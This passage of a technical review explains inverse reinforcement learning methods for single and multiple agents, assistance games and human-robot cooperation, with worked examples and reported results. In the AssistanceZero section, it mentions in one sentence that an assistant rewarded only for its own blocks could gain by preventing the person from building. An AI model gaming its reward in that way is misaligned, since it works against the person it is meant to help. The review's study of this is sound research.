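Under the exponential choice rule, the long-run values Q(s, a) determine the policy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used the fact that they also determine the reward. For a single agent with β = 1,

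r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, the sum runs over the actions, and E averages over the states that may come next.

Suppose that when the knives are clean, a cook's Q values are 2 for chopping and 0 for waiting. V is then log(e² + 1), or about 2.1, which is slightly above 2 because agents in this model also value keeping their choices random. If washing dirty knives has a Q value of 1 and always leads to clean knives, then with γ = 0.9 the reward for washing is about −0.9, which means the cook dislikes washing the knives and does it so that they can chop.

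The cook's choices alone don't determine the Q values, because adding the same number to every action's value in a state changes nothing the cook does. Garg and colleagues therefore search for the Q values that maximise

(average of φ(r) over the expert's steps) − (1 − γ) V(s₀)

The first term favours high rewards for the recorded steps. The second subtracts what the best noisy policy could earn per step on the same reward, so raising the reward everywhere doesn't improve the total. Together they favour a reward on which the expert does about as well as any policy could. The function φ keeps the rewards from growing without limit. One common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2, so raising a recorded step's reward above 2 lowers the total.

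Garg and colleagues proved that this objective has a single best solution when each pair of state and action has its own freely adjustable Q value. That guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, but training still improves only one function. With a single demonstration, their learner scored 5,227 at controlling a simulated humanoid, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On a simpler hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

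The second term depends only on starting states, and training on so few states led to overfitting. Garg and colleagues replaced it with an average of V(s) − γV(s′) over whole trajectories, which has the same value whichever policy produced them. An *offline* learner can therefore use the demonstrations, without a simulator. An *online* learner also uses trajectories that it generates itself.

They acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so can't simply be reused in a different one. The 0.99 correlation is for the environment where the robot learned.

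### Averaging over the other agents

A group treated as a single agent soon has too many joint actions to choose from, as Bui and colleagues point out. Four cars that can each slow down, hold their speed or accelerate already have 81 joint actions. For cooperative teams, Bui and colleagues keep separate values for each agent and combine them with *mixing networks*. Cars at a junction have partly conflicting goals, so each needs its own reward.

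*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* introduces a method for that case, *multi-agent marginal Q-learning* (MAMQL). For each agent, it learns the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what the others are likely to do:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

If a hunter's partner chooses Stag 89% of the time, the hunter's averaged values are 2.67 for Stag and 0.11 for Hare. The hunter chooses between Stag and Hare using the quantal response rule, not the turn-taking rule that Yu and colleagues used.

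With the others' policies held fixed, Q̄ᵢ is an ordinary single-agent value function, so MAMQL can use the objective from *IQ-Learn* for each agent. Unlike the simple reduction to one problem per agent, it doesn't take the other policies from the recordings. It uses the ones it is currently learning, and they change during training. In each round, the algorithm:

1. runs all the current policies in the simulator and stores what happens;
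2. adjusts each agent's Q̄ᵢ, using samples from the demonstrations and from the stored runs;
3. adjusts a separate reward network for each agent.

The third step is necessary because subtracting the next state's value from Q̄ᵢ leaves only a reward averaged over the others' actions. The reward network takes the full joint action, so the algorithm trains it until its average over the others' actions matches that reward. At the junction, each car has only three such conditions per state to determine 81 rewards, one for each joint action. Many sets of rewards meet these conditions, and a penalty on the reward network selects among them.

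The method also takes a shortcut when subtracting the next state's value. It uses only the state that followed in the recording, although a correct calculation would consider every combination of the other agents' actions and the states they lead to. The paper acknowledges that this estimate is biased, but argues that it becomes acceptable once the learned policies resemble the experts', which they do not early in training.

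MAMQL can in principle run offline, but it performed better with simulator runs in the paper's experiments, and the published algorithm also trains the reward network on them. MAMQL computes V by summing over all actions, so it needs a short list of discrete actions, which rules out a robot arm that can move any distance in any direction.

### How well marginal Q-learning works

MAMQL was tested in three simulated worlds, with trained programs as the experts and between 500 and 70,000 recorded steps. In *Gems*, a red and a blue agent move around a grid. Each can collect gems of its own colour for a reward of 1, or both can stand on purple gems at the same time and earn six times as much. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, two agents each receive 10 whenever either delivers an onion soup. The paper's scores combine both agents' rewards, so a soup is worth 20, and the experts' average of 24.3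 amounts to little more than one soup per 50-step episode. At the four-car junction, each car earns 2 for arriving and loses 4 for a collision. Later rewards are discounted, so each car has a reason to go first.

The paper reports that MAMQL beat earlier multi-agent methods in average reward, training time and reward recovery across the three worlds, often by a factor of two to five or more. Such ratios are not very informative in *Overcooked*, because adversarial IRL scored 0.01 there, or one soup in about 2,000 episodes.

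A later comparison in *MA-UITD* gave more mixed results. It used a modified version of Gems and two tasks with moving particles. In the covering task, two agents have to spread out over two landmarks. In the pushing task, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The average returns were:

| | Covering | Pushing, adversary | Pushing, other agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
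| Expert | −21.59 | 0.72 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| Adversarial IRL | −22.14 | −0.04 | −7.89 | 0.52 |
| MAMQL | −28.10 | 0.47 | −7.44 | 2.59 |
| MA-UITD | −21.85 | 0.59 | −7.32 | 2.95 |

MAMQL was better than adversarial IRL in two of the tasks and clearly worse in the third. The difference was clearest in Gems, where half the demonstrations came from agents that cooperated on the purple gems and half from agents that collected only their own gems. Agents trained with MAMQL reproduced both kinds of behaviour, and 50.9% of the gems they collected were purple, while agents trained with adversarial IRL never collected a purple gem.

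The learned rewards look quite different from the returns. These are their linear correlations with the true rewards on recordings that the methods had not seen:

| | Covering | Pushing, adversary | Pushing, other agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | −0.00 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

In the pushing task, MAMQL's agent came close to the expert's return even though its learned reward had no linear relation to the true reward. Potential shaping may explain some of this mismatch, but the learned reward is of very little use for understanding what the agents value.

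### Features, preferences and beliefs

MA-UITD (*multi-agent unilateral inverse temporal difference learning*), the method with the highest correlations, uses only a fixed set of recordings. It was designed for experiments on animals, where researchers have trajectories but no rewards, no model of the dynamics and no way to run a learned policy.

The method builds on a single-agent idea from Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*. Drivers on the same road care about many of the same things, such as speed, lane and distance to the next car, but to different degrees. Filos and colleagues therefore split the reward into *features* Φ, which all agents share, and a *preference vector* w, which holds one agent's weights on them. An action's *successor features* Ψ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after taking it. Multiplying these totals by the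 weights and adding up gives the action's long-run value:

r = Φ · w

Q = Ψ · w

These resemble the feature totals that Abbeel and Ng matched, except that a neural network learns the features. Filos and colleagues trained new agents on the inferred rewards in a simulated roundabout. The agents earned 92% of what the true reward would have given them, compared with 77% with GAIL. Filos and colleagues also proved that their two training losses recover the features only up to potential shaping. They did not consider agents that reason about one another.

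*MA-UITD* adds this reasoning through *belief-conditioned successor features*, which are the feature totals an agent can expect from its own action, averaged over what it believes the others will do.

Suppose a cook is deciding whether to go to the sink. Going gets the cook a clean pan if the sink is free, but a bump if their partner goes there too. Waiting gets neither. Ignoring later steps, a cook who thinks the partner will go with probability 0.2 expects 0.8 pans and 0.2 bumps from going. If the cook values a pan at 1 and a bump at −2, going is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the cook usually goes. If the cook instead thinks the probability is 0.5, going is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the cook usually waits, even though their preferences are the same.

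The assumption about how agents reason therefore determines what each agent believes about the others, while the form of the reward stays the same. If each agent's belief matches the others' actual policies, the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium. If a level-2 agent believes the others are at level 1, this is the level-k model that Tian and colleagues used for drivers. An observer who assumes the wrong belief still infers the wrong preferences, as with the hunter who misjudged a partner.

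The paper's experiments all assume that beliefs match the recorded behaviour. Under this assumption, the method can't represent a cook who misjudges the partner. The paper leaves inferring beliefs together with rewards to future work.

### Two losses and no simulator

MA-UITD alternates between two losses. The *contrastive loss* makes the values explain the recorded choices. With continuous actions, the exponential rule would require an integral over every possible action, which is usually impossible to compute. The algorithm instead compares the action that the agent took with a handful of alternatives:

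−log [exp(q⁺/τ) / (exp(q⁺/τ) + Σ exp(qₖ⁻/τ))]

Here q⁺ is the value of the recorded action, the qₖ⁻ are the values of the alternatives, and the temperature τ measures how noisy the agent's choices are. If the recorded action has a value of 2, three alternatives have values of 1, 0 and −1, and τ is 1, the fraction is 0.64. Raising the recorded action's value to 3 increases the fraction to 0.83 and lowers the loss.

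The alternatives are actions that the same agent took at other moments in the recordings. This is convenient but distorts the values somewhat. Taken alone, the loss is lowest when an action's value reflects how much more common the action is in this state than in the recordings overall. If an animal runs forward nearly everywhere, the learned values would understate how much it values running forward. With discrete actions, the algorithm avoids this distortion by comparing the recorded action with every other possible action.

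The *consistency loss* links the values to the reward. For each recorded step, it requires

Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≈ Φ(s′) + γ Ψ̄ᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)

where Ψ̄ᵢ stands for agent i's belief-conditioned successor features, and s′ and aᵢ′ are the next recorded state and action. If a cook expects 3 clean pans from now on, and 0.9 times the expectation one step later is 2, the new state itself must supply 1. Ordinary *temporal-difference learning* uses this equation to find the totals from known features. Here the algorithm fits the totals to behaviour and works back to the features, hence "inverse". A recorded step already contains what the partner did and what happened next, so the method needs no model of either. After training, the reward for reaching a state is Φ(s′) · wᵢ.

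Using the recordings this way assumes that agents choose their actions independently once the state is known. The Gems data may violate that assumption because they mix cooperative and competitive episodes. A red agent heading for a purple gem is more likely to have a partner doing the same, so the average reflects that kind of partner rather than a typical one.

The set-up also partly explains the high correlations in the simulated tasks. MA-UITD can only learn rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, which suits tasks where the true rewards depend on where the agents end up. In the covering task, its reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks, so it did not have to learn that distance matters. The other methods received the same information but did not have the restriction on rewards. Still, the learned reward captured how the task works, because when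 one agent was near a landmark, the other landmark became more rewarding for its partner.

Results were less consistent with continuous actions. The correlation was 0.83 in the covering task, about 0.65 for both agents in Gems, and 0.72 and 0.34 for the two roles in the pushing task, where the learned adversary scored −2.29, far below the expert's −0.06. In Gems, the learned agents averaged 3.98 and the experts 3.34, so the agents did not copy the experts exactly. Agreement in the ranking of rewards was also modest, between 0.29 and 0.40. The paper suggests that many steps have nearly equal rewards, so small errors can reverse their order.

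### Leaders and followers among mice

*MA-UITD* also applied the method to recordings of five pairs of mice. To get a reward, both mice had to go to the same zone of an arena. During training, each pair settled into stable roles of leader and follower. The state was the position of both mice's necks, and each mouse's action was the movement of its own neck. Because a mouse might value almost anything, the paper limited the reward function to a sum of three parts: the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

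The leader's inferred reward depended mostly on its location in the arena. The follower's depended less on location and rose steeply when the two animals were close together. At the short distance where the paper compared the two roles, followers had higher rewards than leaders (p = 0.026). The paper concludes that leaders seek out particular locations and followers are motivated to stay near the leader.

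This is a plausible description of the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what the mice want. Five pairs is a small sample, and nobody knows the true rewards. The form of the inferred reward may also favour the conclusion. The experimenters rewarded the mice for being in the right zone together, and a sum of separate parts for position and distance can't fully express that condition. A follower that stays close only to get its reward could therefore look like one that values closeness for its own sake. The paper proposes comparing inferred rewards with recordings of brain activity, which could provide evidence that doesn't come from the same trajectories.

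### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Many rewards are compatible with the recordings, and MA-UITD returns only one of them. The paper warns that the method's reward estimates outside the observed states depend largely on regularisation (the penalties that keep the solution simple) and on the kind of function the network tends to produce. Two networks could fit recordings of the same two mice equally well and still assign different rewards to a corner of the arena that neither mouse visited.

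The same applies to actions that the experts avoided. Suppose the two cooks are so careful that they never collide. The contrastive loss can give a low value to stepping into the partner's path, but the recordings contain no collision, so the consistency loss has no data on what that action leads to or how bad it is. An algorithm with a simulator could try the action and observe the resulting collision, though it would still have to infer how much the cooks mind colliding.

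## Inferring a partner's reward while interacting with it

A robot that works beside the cook can create situations that no recording contains. If it reaches for a pan the cook was about to pick up, it sees how the cook responds. The cook may also realise that the robot is learning and change their behaviour to help it. Neither effect occurs when the robot learns from recordings, because it has no influence on what the cook does in them.

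### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person and a robot who act in the same Markov game and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is a set of numbers that represents what the person wants. Chance draws θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. After that, both see the state and each other's actions. The robot's payoff depends on θ, so it has a reason to work out θ from what the person does. Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*.

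In an assistance game, the robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. If it instead adopted the inferred reward as its own, then after watching someone make coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a *partially observable* Markov decision process, a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, and the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ from the past. The problem is still hard because a solution must specify what the person would do for every possible θ. The number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ, so four actions and ten values give about a million plans to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018)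 removed this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Their version also works with people who are not perfectly rational.

### Why an expert should sometimes teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that an expert can do better by not acting optimally. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1.

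Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer that the person prefers staples, but not how strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

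Over the whole game, making two staples gives a total reward of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips gives 92θ, and making one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore best when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

A robot that assumes ordinary expert behaviour would see one of each and conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. This mistake is harmless here, because 50 of each is the robot's best choice for every θ in that range. If the robot could choose any mixture of items, it might act on a precise estimate that the evidence didn't support.

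Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to act alone. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL to infer the reward from the person's path. An ordinary expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching expert gave up some reward so that its path's feature totals would be closer to those the true reward would produce on average. In one example, it visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots that learned from the teacher lost less reward when acting alone than those that learned from the ordinary expert.

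Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy expert. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that have the same best path.

### When the robot expects a teacher

The robot can also assume that the person is teaching, and so infer more from each action. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if that assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, an ordinary person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

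Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour lowers that probability to 1/3, while one that expects teaching lowers it to 0. If the person was simply walking somewhere, the second robot's certainty is unjustified.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because a teacher, by definition, chooses behaviour that helps this robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour would. With an ordinary person, it does at least as well as any other robot could, including one that expects teaching, because it is the best response to ordinary behaviour.

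They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The robot that assumed ordinary behaviour inferred the reward more accurately in both groups, though the difference was not statistically significant among those trying to teach.

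This is surprising because researchers had fitted the teaching model to these same data. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. In a simulation with this mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed, but this explains only part of the result. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's actions better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring the reward behind them.

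### Building a house without seeing the plan

Early assistance games had about ten possible rewards or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect change.

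PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this because most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. Its neural network has four outputs: the assistant's likely next actions, the expected future reward, the probable type of block at each location in the finished house, and the person's likely next action. Before acting, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations, much as the chess program AlphaZero does. Working with the same simulated person, PPO built at most 7% of the house even after tuning, while AssistanceZero built 27%.

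The simulated person also matters, because an assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may be little help to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with human builders. The table shows how much of a house each completed alone:

| | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |
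| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning combined with planning | 26% | 75% | 91% |

The reward maximisers built too quickly and predicted people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. This is evidence against the noisy-optimal choice rules that much of IRL relies on, at least for tasks this long. The combined model produced the best assistants. Trained with it, AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

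Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an experienced human player's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

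AssistanceZero solves a narrower problem than IRL usually does. Its designers gave it the form of the reward and trained it on houses whose plans were known, so it only had to infer which house the person wanted. The simulated person's policy also stayed fixed while the assistant trained, so training didn't search for ways both could change to communicate better.

### Asking, acting and being corrected

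An assistant that can talk can ask what the person wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extended assistance games to language models. Its method, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the estimated improvement is large enough to justify asking.

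Suppose the kitchen robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the cook wants sliced onions and a 40% chance of diced. The right cut is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. Slicing immediately is worth 6 on average, while asking first is worth 9, so the robot should ask. But sliced onions can still be diced. If the cook can correct the robot, and a correction subtracts 2, slicing immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the robot should start slicing.

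In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task, it often found that asking had no advantage when users could correct its answers. Language models simulated the users in both tasks, so the results don't show how well REVOIR predicts real people's answers.

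*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the person's goal. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the person.

### Learning from responses to one's own actions

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) worked out what a learner can gain by choosing informative actions. In each episode, the learner announces its policy and the expert responds. The learner's policy becomes part of the expert's environment, as in the reduction to one problem per agent, but here the learner can change that environment. Only rewards consistent with every response remain feasible.

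For example, a robot might control the doors in a maze where a person values room A at 10, room B at 6 and room C at 1. With all doors open, the person goes to A, which shows only that A is the best room. If the robot locks A, the person goes to B, which shows that B is better than C. The robot can also measure how much more the person values A than B by announcing that A's door will open with probability p and that anyone who finds it shut will get nothing. The person tries A only if 10p is greater than 6, so by varying p the robot can find the switch at p = 0.6, which is the ratio of B's value to A's.

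A passive observer would have to wait for someone else to lock the door. However, each experiment reduces the players' reward. Locking A gives both players 6 instead of 10 in that episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues measure this loss as *regret*, the total shortfall compared with the best policy the learner could have announced in each episode. In simulated mazes and randomly generated decision problems, interaction gave much better estimates of the reward than ordinary IRL. The advantage depends on how much the learner can influence the outcomes of the expert's actions, so a robot that controls no doors learns little more than an observer.

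### When the two rewards differ

In a shared-reward game, helping the expert and helping oneself are the same thing. A car and a pedestrian at a crossing both want to avoid a collision, but they have different destinations. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, set out to handle any relationship between the two rewards. The learner can observe its own rewards but not the expert's. Their algorithm, BISIRL, keeps an adjustable reward function for each party and repeats four steps:

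1. Compute policies for both parties from the current reward functions.
2. Use the learner's policy with the real expert and record what happens.
3. In an inner loop, adjust the expert's reward function to make the recorded actions more likely.
4. In an outer loop, adjust the learner's reward function so that the resulting policies earn more of the learner's actual reward.

The learner already observes its own rewards, but Mao and colleagues still adjust a reward function for it so that both policies come from the same game. Adjusting this function controls the learner's policy, and the actual rewards determine whether an adjustment was an improvement.

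The outer loop needs to know how the learner's return would change if its reward parameters changed. There is a direct effect on the policies and an indirect one, because the inner loop would then fit a different reward for the expert. Calculating both exactly requires second derivatives, which are expensive. BISIRL estimates the necessary derivatives by changing all the parameters at once in a random direction Δ, then in the opposite direction. For a function f of the parameters θ, the estimated slope for parameter i is

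[f(θ + pΔ) − f(θ − pΔ)] / (2pΔᵢ)

where p is a small number. A single estimate is noisy because every parameter contributes to the difference, but much of the noise averages out over many random directions. With 100 parameters, changing them one at a time would take 200 evaluations, while this takes two. The saving is large because each evaluation involves training new policies.

Mao and colleagues proved that the average squared size of the outer gradient over K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so running four times as many rounds halves the bound. A small gradient means that small changes to the learner's parameters would make little difference to its return, but the learner may not have found the best policy or the expert's true reward.

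The theory also covers only part of the general problem. Its formula for the joint policy adds the two rewards and has both parties maximise the total, as a team would. If their interests were directly opposed, the total would always be zero and the formula would have both act at random. The derivatives also treat the recorded data as fixed, so they omit how the expert's behaviour would change in response to a new learner policy. The algorithm accounts for such changes only when it collects new data in the next round. Evidence for the general case therefore has to come from the experiments.

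### Four simulated tests

Mao and colleagues used simulated experts in four tasks. In the *deception* task, two cooperating agents try to reach a target while hiding its location from an adversary, who is the expert. In *StarCraft*, the learner and the expert fight a stronger enemy together. In the *crossing* task, a robot has to respect a pedestrian's right of way. In the *security* task, a defender blocks connections in an eight-machine network while an attacker tries to compromise the machines.

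The table shows the learner's return. The first baseline is given both true rewards, and the second is given demonstrations generated from both. Of the last two, one assumes that the parties share one reward, and the other learns from demonstrations that don't change as the learner improves.

| | True rewards known | Demonstrations from both | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed | Fixed demonstrations |
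|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 5.03 | 5.12 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.89 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Crossing | −20.22 | −20.63 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Security | −16.96 | −17.08 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL came within 5% of the first baseline in every task, with much less information. Assuming a shared reward worked in StarCraft, where the agents did share one, but failed badly at the crossing.

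In the deception experiments, Mao and colleagues scored each learned policy together with the learned imitation of the expert. An imitation that plays the adversary badly raises the learner's return, which is why the two weakest methods have the highest returns. The scores should therefore be judged by how close they are to the first column. The table doesn't directly measure how well the learner would do against the real expert.

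### The risks of learning from a live partner

At the crossing, collisions were rare at first because both simulated parties moved almost at random. Collisions increased once the parties began heading for their destinations, then fell as the learned rewards gave more weight to avoiding them. After about 100 rounds, both parties usually arrived safely. With real pedestrians, the collisions caused by the intermediate policies would be unacceptable, so a robot would need separate safety limits or a simulator with realistic pedestrians to learn this way.

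Partners may also change their behavior while the learner studies them. A cook who finds that the robot keeps blocking the sink may start washing up earlier. If the robot combines old and new observations without allowing for its own effect on the cook, it may mistake the new habit for a change in what the cook wants.

A partner with different interests may mislead the learner on purpose. Suppose an attacker values one server at 10 and another at 6. By attacking the second server for a few rounds, the attacker gives up 4 each time but may lead the defender to guard the wrong server. The person in the paperclip example likewise accepted a small loss to influence what the robot believed. BISIRL cannot represent such a plan because it interprets each recorded attack as evidence of what the attacker wants in the current game.

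## Machines trained on how people interact

When the experts are human, researchers have no true reward to compare the learned one with. Some instead test whether the learned model acts as the people did, and others test whether people get more done when working with it. A model that does well on the first test may not do well on the second. For example, a robot could predict exactly when a cook will reach for a pan and still reach for it at the same moment.

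### A robot in one of two roles

Sengadu Suresh and colleagues recorded pairs of people sorting onions and then put a robot arm in one person's place. Their method, *decentralised adversarial IRL* (Dec-AIRL), assumes the two people share one reward, which depends on both people's situations and actions. It learns this reward by adversarial training, much as Yu and colleagues did, but restricts what each agent's policy can use.

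In a Markov game, every agent sees the whole state, but two people sorting onions at a table don't. Each inspects an onion for blemishes and decides whether to keep it, and the other can't see the decision until the onion goes into the bin or back on the conveyor. A policy trained on the whole state may come to rely on that hidden decision. In one example, a robot running such a policy wrongly inferred that its partner would throw an onion away, and it moved to put its own onion back on the conveyor just as the partner did the same.

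Dec-AIRL instead uses a *decentralised Markov decision process*, in which agent i chooses its action from its own local state sᵢ, and the two local states together make up the whole state. During training, the classifier and the network that estimates future rewards still take both agents' states as input. Each policy takes only its own agent's state, so the robot can run its policy without access to the person's local state. The robot doesn't use the learned reward after training, and neither of the paper's two experiments trains a new policy on it.

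The first experiment was a simulation in which a robot arm feeds a patient, who moves towards the spoon. The experts were trained programs in both roles, so no people took part. Touching the patient anywhere except the mouth counted as an unwanted contact. During the test, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues slightly shifted the information about the patient's position to imitate imperfect cameras. The averages over 100 episodes were:

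| | Steps to finish | Unwanted contacts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL (an imitation method) | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The two weaker methods need exact data on the patient's joints and head position, so the shifted data affected them most. The result is good evidence for restricting policies to local information, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the learned reward.

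In the onion experiment, four pairs of people each sorted ten batches of ten onions, while a depth camera behind each person filmed the other. A neural network converted the video into about 25,000 pairs of joint states and actions. Each person's state recorded where the onion and the hand were, whether the onion looked good, and whether both people were reaching for the table at once. The actions included picking up an onion, inspecting it and waiting. In an evaluation over 2,304 states of the task, the Dec-AIRL policies caused 27 clashes, compared with 96 for multi-agent adversarial IRL and 153 for Co-GAIL.

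A physical robot then sorted onions with members of the laboratory in five sessions of ten onions. Two people working together had correctly placed an average of nine onions out of ten. A person and a robot averaged about seven with Dec-AIRL and six with multi-agent adversarial IRL. A difference of one onion per session between the two methods is small over only five sessions. The image classifier also made mistakes, which may explain some of the sorting errors.

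The human sorters also followed a fixed routine, so although the experiment shows that a robot can take over a role it learned from people, it does not show how well the robot would work with someone who behaves freely. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues suggest that if a partner departs from the demonstrations, the robot could start from its learned policy and continue learning while it works.

### Predicting pedestrians

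Unlike the two sorters, who have a common goal, people crossing a square have different destinations and usually don't know each other. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) infers a separate reward for each pedestrian. Each reward depends on the pedestrian's distance from their destination, their distance from other people and the effort of moving.

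The method extends the feature matching of Ziebart and colleagues by adjusting one pedestrian's weights at a time. Before each adjustment, a game solver simulates how everyone would walk under the current rewards. The algorithm cycles through the pedestrians until the weights converge.

The solver has difficulty with ordinary walking. It predicts a pedestrian's choices from the curvature of the reward, meaning how quickly the reward falls as the pedestrian leaves the expected path. People mostly walk in straight lines at a steady speed, which makes the approximated reward almost flat, so the solver has to invert a matrix that is close to having no inverse. Chandra and colleagues keep the calculation stable by adding a correction to the matrix that describes how much each person's movements vary, but this makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. They chose the correction by rule of thumb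 and left open how much it can change the predicted behaviour.

They tested the method on five standard recordings of pedestrians and on Speedway, their own recording of a busy campus crossing. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and real positions:

| | Speedway | Average of the five standard recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent maximum-entropy IRL | 0.40 | 0.52 |
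| Multi-agent IRL | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Trajectron++ (neural prediction, no reward) | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Expert-Goals (neural prediction, no reward) | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Giving each pedestrian a separate reward clearly improved on single-agent IRL. The paper's abstract reports a more than twofold improvement on Speedway, but that improvement is on the standard recordings. The error on Speedway fell by only 35%.

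The lead over neural prediction on Speedway is less convincing, because the dataset contains only 20 pedestrians' paths, five in each of four directions. Chandra and colleagues made 500 scenes from these by combining one path from each of three directions in every possible way. Unless the 20 people all crossed together, many of these scenes never took place, and the people in them weren't reacting to one another. The same path may also appear in both training and test scenes. Neural predictors usually need more data than this, and they were slightly better on the standard recordings. Robot navigation motivated the work, but the tests measured only prediction.

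### Rewards for drivers

Two studies from 2026 inferred what drivers want from recordings of real traffic. The more recent, *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026), fitted a model to 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The model describes each driver by a cost, which is a reward with the opposite sign. The cost has weights for goals such as keeping to a preferred speed, accelerating gently, leaving a gap and avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic. Each driver also notices the others' movements with a delay of up to three seconds. The algorithm fits ten such parameters per vehicle. For each set of values it tries, it computes the drivers' approximate Nash equilibrium, and it searches for values that bring the simulated paths closer to the recorded ones.

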